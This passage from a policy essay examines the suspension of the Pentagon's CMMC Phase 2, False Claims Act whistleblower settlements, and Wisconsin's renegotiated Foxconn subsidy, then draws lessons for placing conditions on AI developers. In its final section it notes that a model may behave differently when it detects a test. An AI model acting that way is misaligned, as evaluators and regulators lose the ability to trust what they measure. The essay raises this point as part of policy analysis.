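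The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* directed officials to remove outside assessments from existing contracts as well as new ones. The procedures also suspended waivers, since there was no longer an outside assessment to waive. On September 3, the Pentagon made the change binding on contracting officers through another class deviation, which will be harder to reverse than the original pause, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026). The General Services Administration also used a class deviation a few weeks later to add its AI testing rights.

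In October, a Pentagon task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, including clearer labels for protected information and a possible narrower restart of phase two, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). No approved restart or new deadline appears to have become public by early December. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* reported that officials declined to rule out canceling the program when they announced the suspension.

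The program created a group with a stake in keeping it, as the argument from sunk investment predicts. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, told the Pentagon that nothing could replace third-party checks. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a Redspin survey were still working toward the middle level or had already reached it, and that their security spending had barely changed. Redspin sells assessments, so its respondents may be unusually committed. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026), however, describes two other vendor surveys in which contractors' confidence rose but their ability to prove compliance lagged. The program's supporters were not strong enough to prevent the suspension.

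### Lawsuits by insiders

Because there are few inspections, much of the enforcement depends on the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that knowingly make false claims for government money or false statements to support such claims. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A company can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

An employee or anyone else with evidence can sue on the government's behalf. The case begins in secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. If the department takes over the case and recovers money, the person who sued usually receives 15 to 25 percent. If it declines, the person can continue alone and receive 25 to 30 percent of any recovery, though the department can still ask the court to dismiss the case.

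In 2025, the defense contractor MORSE Corp agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a suit brought by an insider, who received $851,000. According to the Justice Department, MORSE had reported a security score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant later put the score at −142, but the company took almost a year to correct its report. Georgia Tech Research Corporation paid $875,000 the same year to settle a suit by two former members of the university's cybersecurity team. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* notes that liability comes from the false certification, so the government can act before a hacker steals anything.

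These suits raise the chance of detection without requiring more inspectors, because the people who know a score is false often work for the company. They may still be too rare to deter a small contractor. In June 2026, a company called Logzone paid roughly $500,000 after a Pentagon audit contradicted its nearly perfect score. If complying costs $388,600 and the only risk is a settlement of that size, a company can expect to save money by lying unless its chance of having to pay is above 78 percent. Legal fees and the possible loss of future contracts make lying less attractive.

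Official leniency can also weaken private suits. A company can argue in its defense that the requirement was not "material", meaning that it didn't matter to the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that if an agency pays a claim in full despite knowing of the violation, this is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that routinely overlooks a condition may therefore make it harder for an employee to enforce that condition in court.

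### Wisconsin's contract with Foxconn

Foxconn, the Taiwanese company best known for assembling iPhones, planned a $10 billion factory in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, that would make large display panels and create up to 13,000 jobs. The November 2017 contract offered up to $1.5 billion in tax credits for wages and $1.35 billion for buildings and equipment. The state would pay the credits in cash if they exceeded Foxconn's tax bill, but only after the company had met that year's minimum number of jobs.

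Foxconn missed the 2018 minimum of 260 jobs. For 2019 it needed 520 and reported 550, but the Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation, the state agency that ran the program, counted only 281 that qualified. In October 2020, the agency refused to pay. It also pointed out that Foxconn was not building the large-panel factory described in the contract.

That month, Josh Dzieza reported in an investigation for The Verge that Foxconn had rushed to hire people before the job count and given many of them little to do. Even when the target is as simple as a number of jobs, an agency can therefore be misled if it accepts a company's total without checking it.

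In April 2021, Wisconsin and Foxconn replaced the contract. Foxconn could earn up to $80 million for creating 1,454 jobs and investing $672 million by 2026. The maximum credit fell from about $219,000 per planned job to about $55,000. Foxconn got easier targets, but Wisconsin would pay much less for meeting them. Intel, by contrast, got easier milestones and faster payment in 2025 in exchange for shares in the company.

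Wisconsin was in a good position to refuse. The state still held the money, and Foxconn had no large factory there that it could threaten to close. Governor Tony Evers had also criticized the deal before defeating Scott Walker, the governor who made it, so he could enforce the contract without admitting a mistake.

The credits were only part of the public cost. State and local governments had spent at least $400 million by October 2020, largely on land and infrastructure, according to The Verge. They bought out homeowners and widened roads before Foxconn had shown that it would build the promised factory.

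| Public support | Did payment depend on results? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original state tax credits, up to $2.85 billion | Yes, on jobs and investment | Wisconsin paid nothing under the original terms |
| Replacement credits, up to $80 million | Yes, on smaller targets | Foxconn began earning credits |
| Land, roads and utilities, at least $400 million | Mostly no | Governments had already spent the money |

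Local officials had some protection for their share. Foxconn had guaranteed that, from 2023, it would pay property tax as if its development were worth at least $1.4 billion, whatever it built. Microsoft later bought a large part of the land for AI data centers, so the roads and power lines kept some value. But the state had no right to recover the cost of a highway from Foxconn if the company hired too few people.

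### How often governments recover money

Wisconsin's refusal may not be typical. *Money-Back Guarantees for Taxpayers* (2012), one of the broadest surveys, examined the rules of 238 state subsidy programs. It was published by Good Jobs First, a research group that often criticizes business subsidies. About nine in ten programs required companies to report on jobs or other results, but in nearly a third of those, the agency did not independently verify the reports. Around three quarters of all the programs had some penalty for companies that fell short.

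The survey is better evidence about the rules than about how often states enforce them. To calculate an enforcement rate, researchers would need a list of every company that missed its targets, including those whose false reports nobody checked. Suppose 100 companies fall short, 50 admit it, and the state recovers money from 20. The state's records would show an enforcement rate of 40 percent instead of the true 20 percent. If officials amended contracts before a deadline, as Texas often did, some failures would no longer count as breaches, and the records could overstate enforcement further.

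### How far the comparison with AI goes

Wisconsin could check Foxconn's job claims against payroll records. Defense assessors have a harder task, but they can still check 110 written requirements one at a time. There is no comparable list for establishing whether an AI model is safe. An agency can confirm that a developer ran a test or restricted access to its model weights, much as an assessor confirms that a contractor uses two-factor login. But as Davies said of the defense program, "Compliance doesn't equal security," and neither check proves that the system will withstand a new attack.

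A three-year certificate would also work poorly for AI. Developers may replace a model several times in that period, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. An AI condition would have to require new tests after each major change, so verification could cost more per company than it does in defense.

Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models, compared with 80,000 defense contractors that need certification. If the government could hire a small team of specialists, they could examine all of those developers. The defense program's problems are more relevant to conditions on the thousands of companies that sell AI products to agencies. CSIS found that large defense contractors had begun demanding the middle level of certification from small suppliers that had no access to controlled information, in case they needed it later. A testing duty could spread in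 the same way to software firms that pose little risk.

The False Claims Act could help enforce AI conditions, but only if companies have to make specific statements. An employee could show that a developer lied about running a security test on a particular version before delivery. It would be much harder to prove that a promise to "use AI responsibly" was false.

Foxconn's contract is a good model for conditions that a company can meet before it gets paid. For example, a government could withhold part of a data center subsidy until evaluators confirm they have had full access to a model. Withholding money works less well against sudden and irreversible harm. When Foxconn missed its targets, Wisconsin kept money it would otherwise have paid for the jobs. But if a developer neglects security and someone steals a model's weights, withholding the rest of the subsidy won't recover them.
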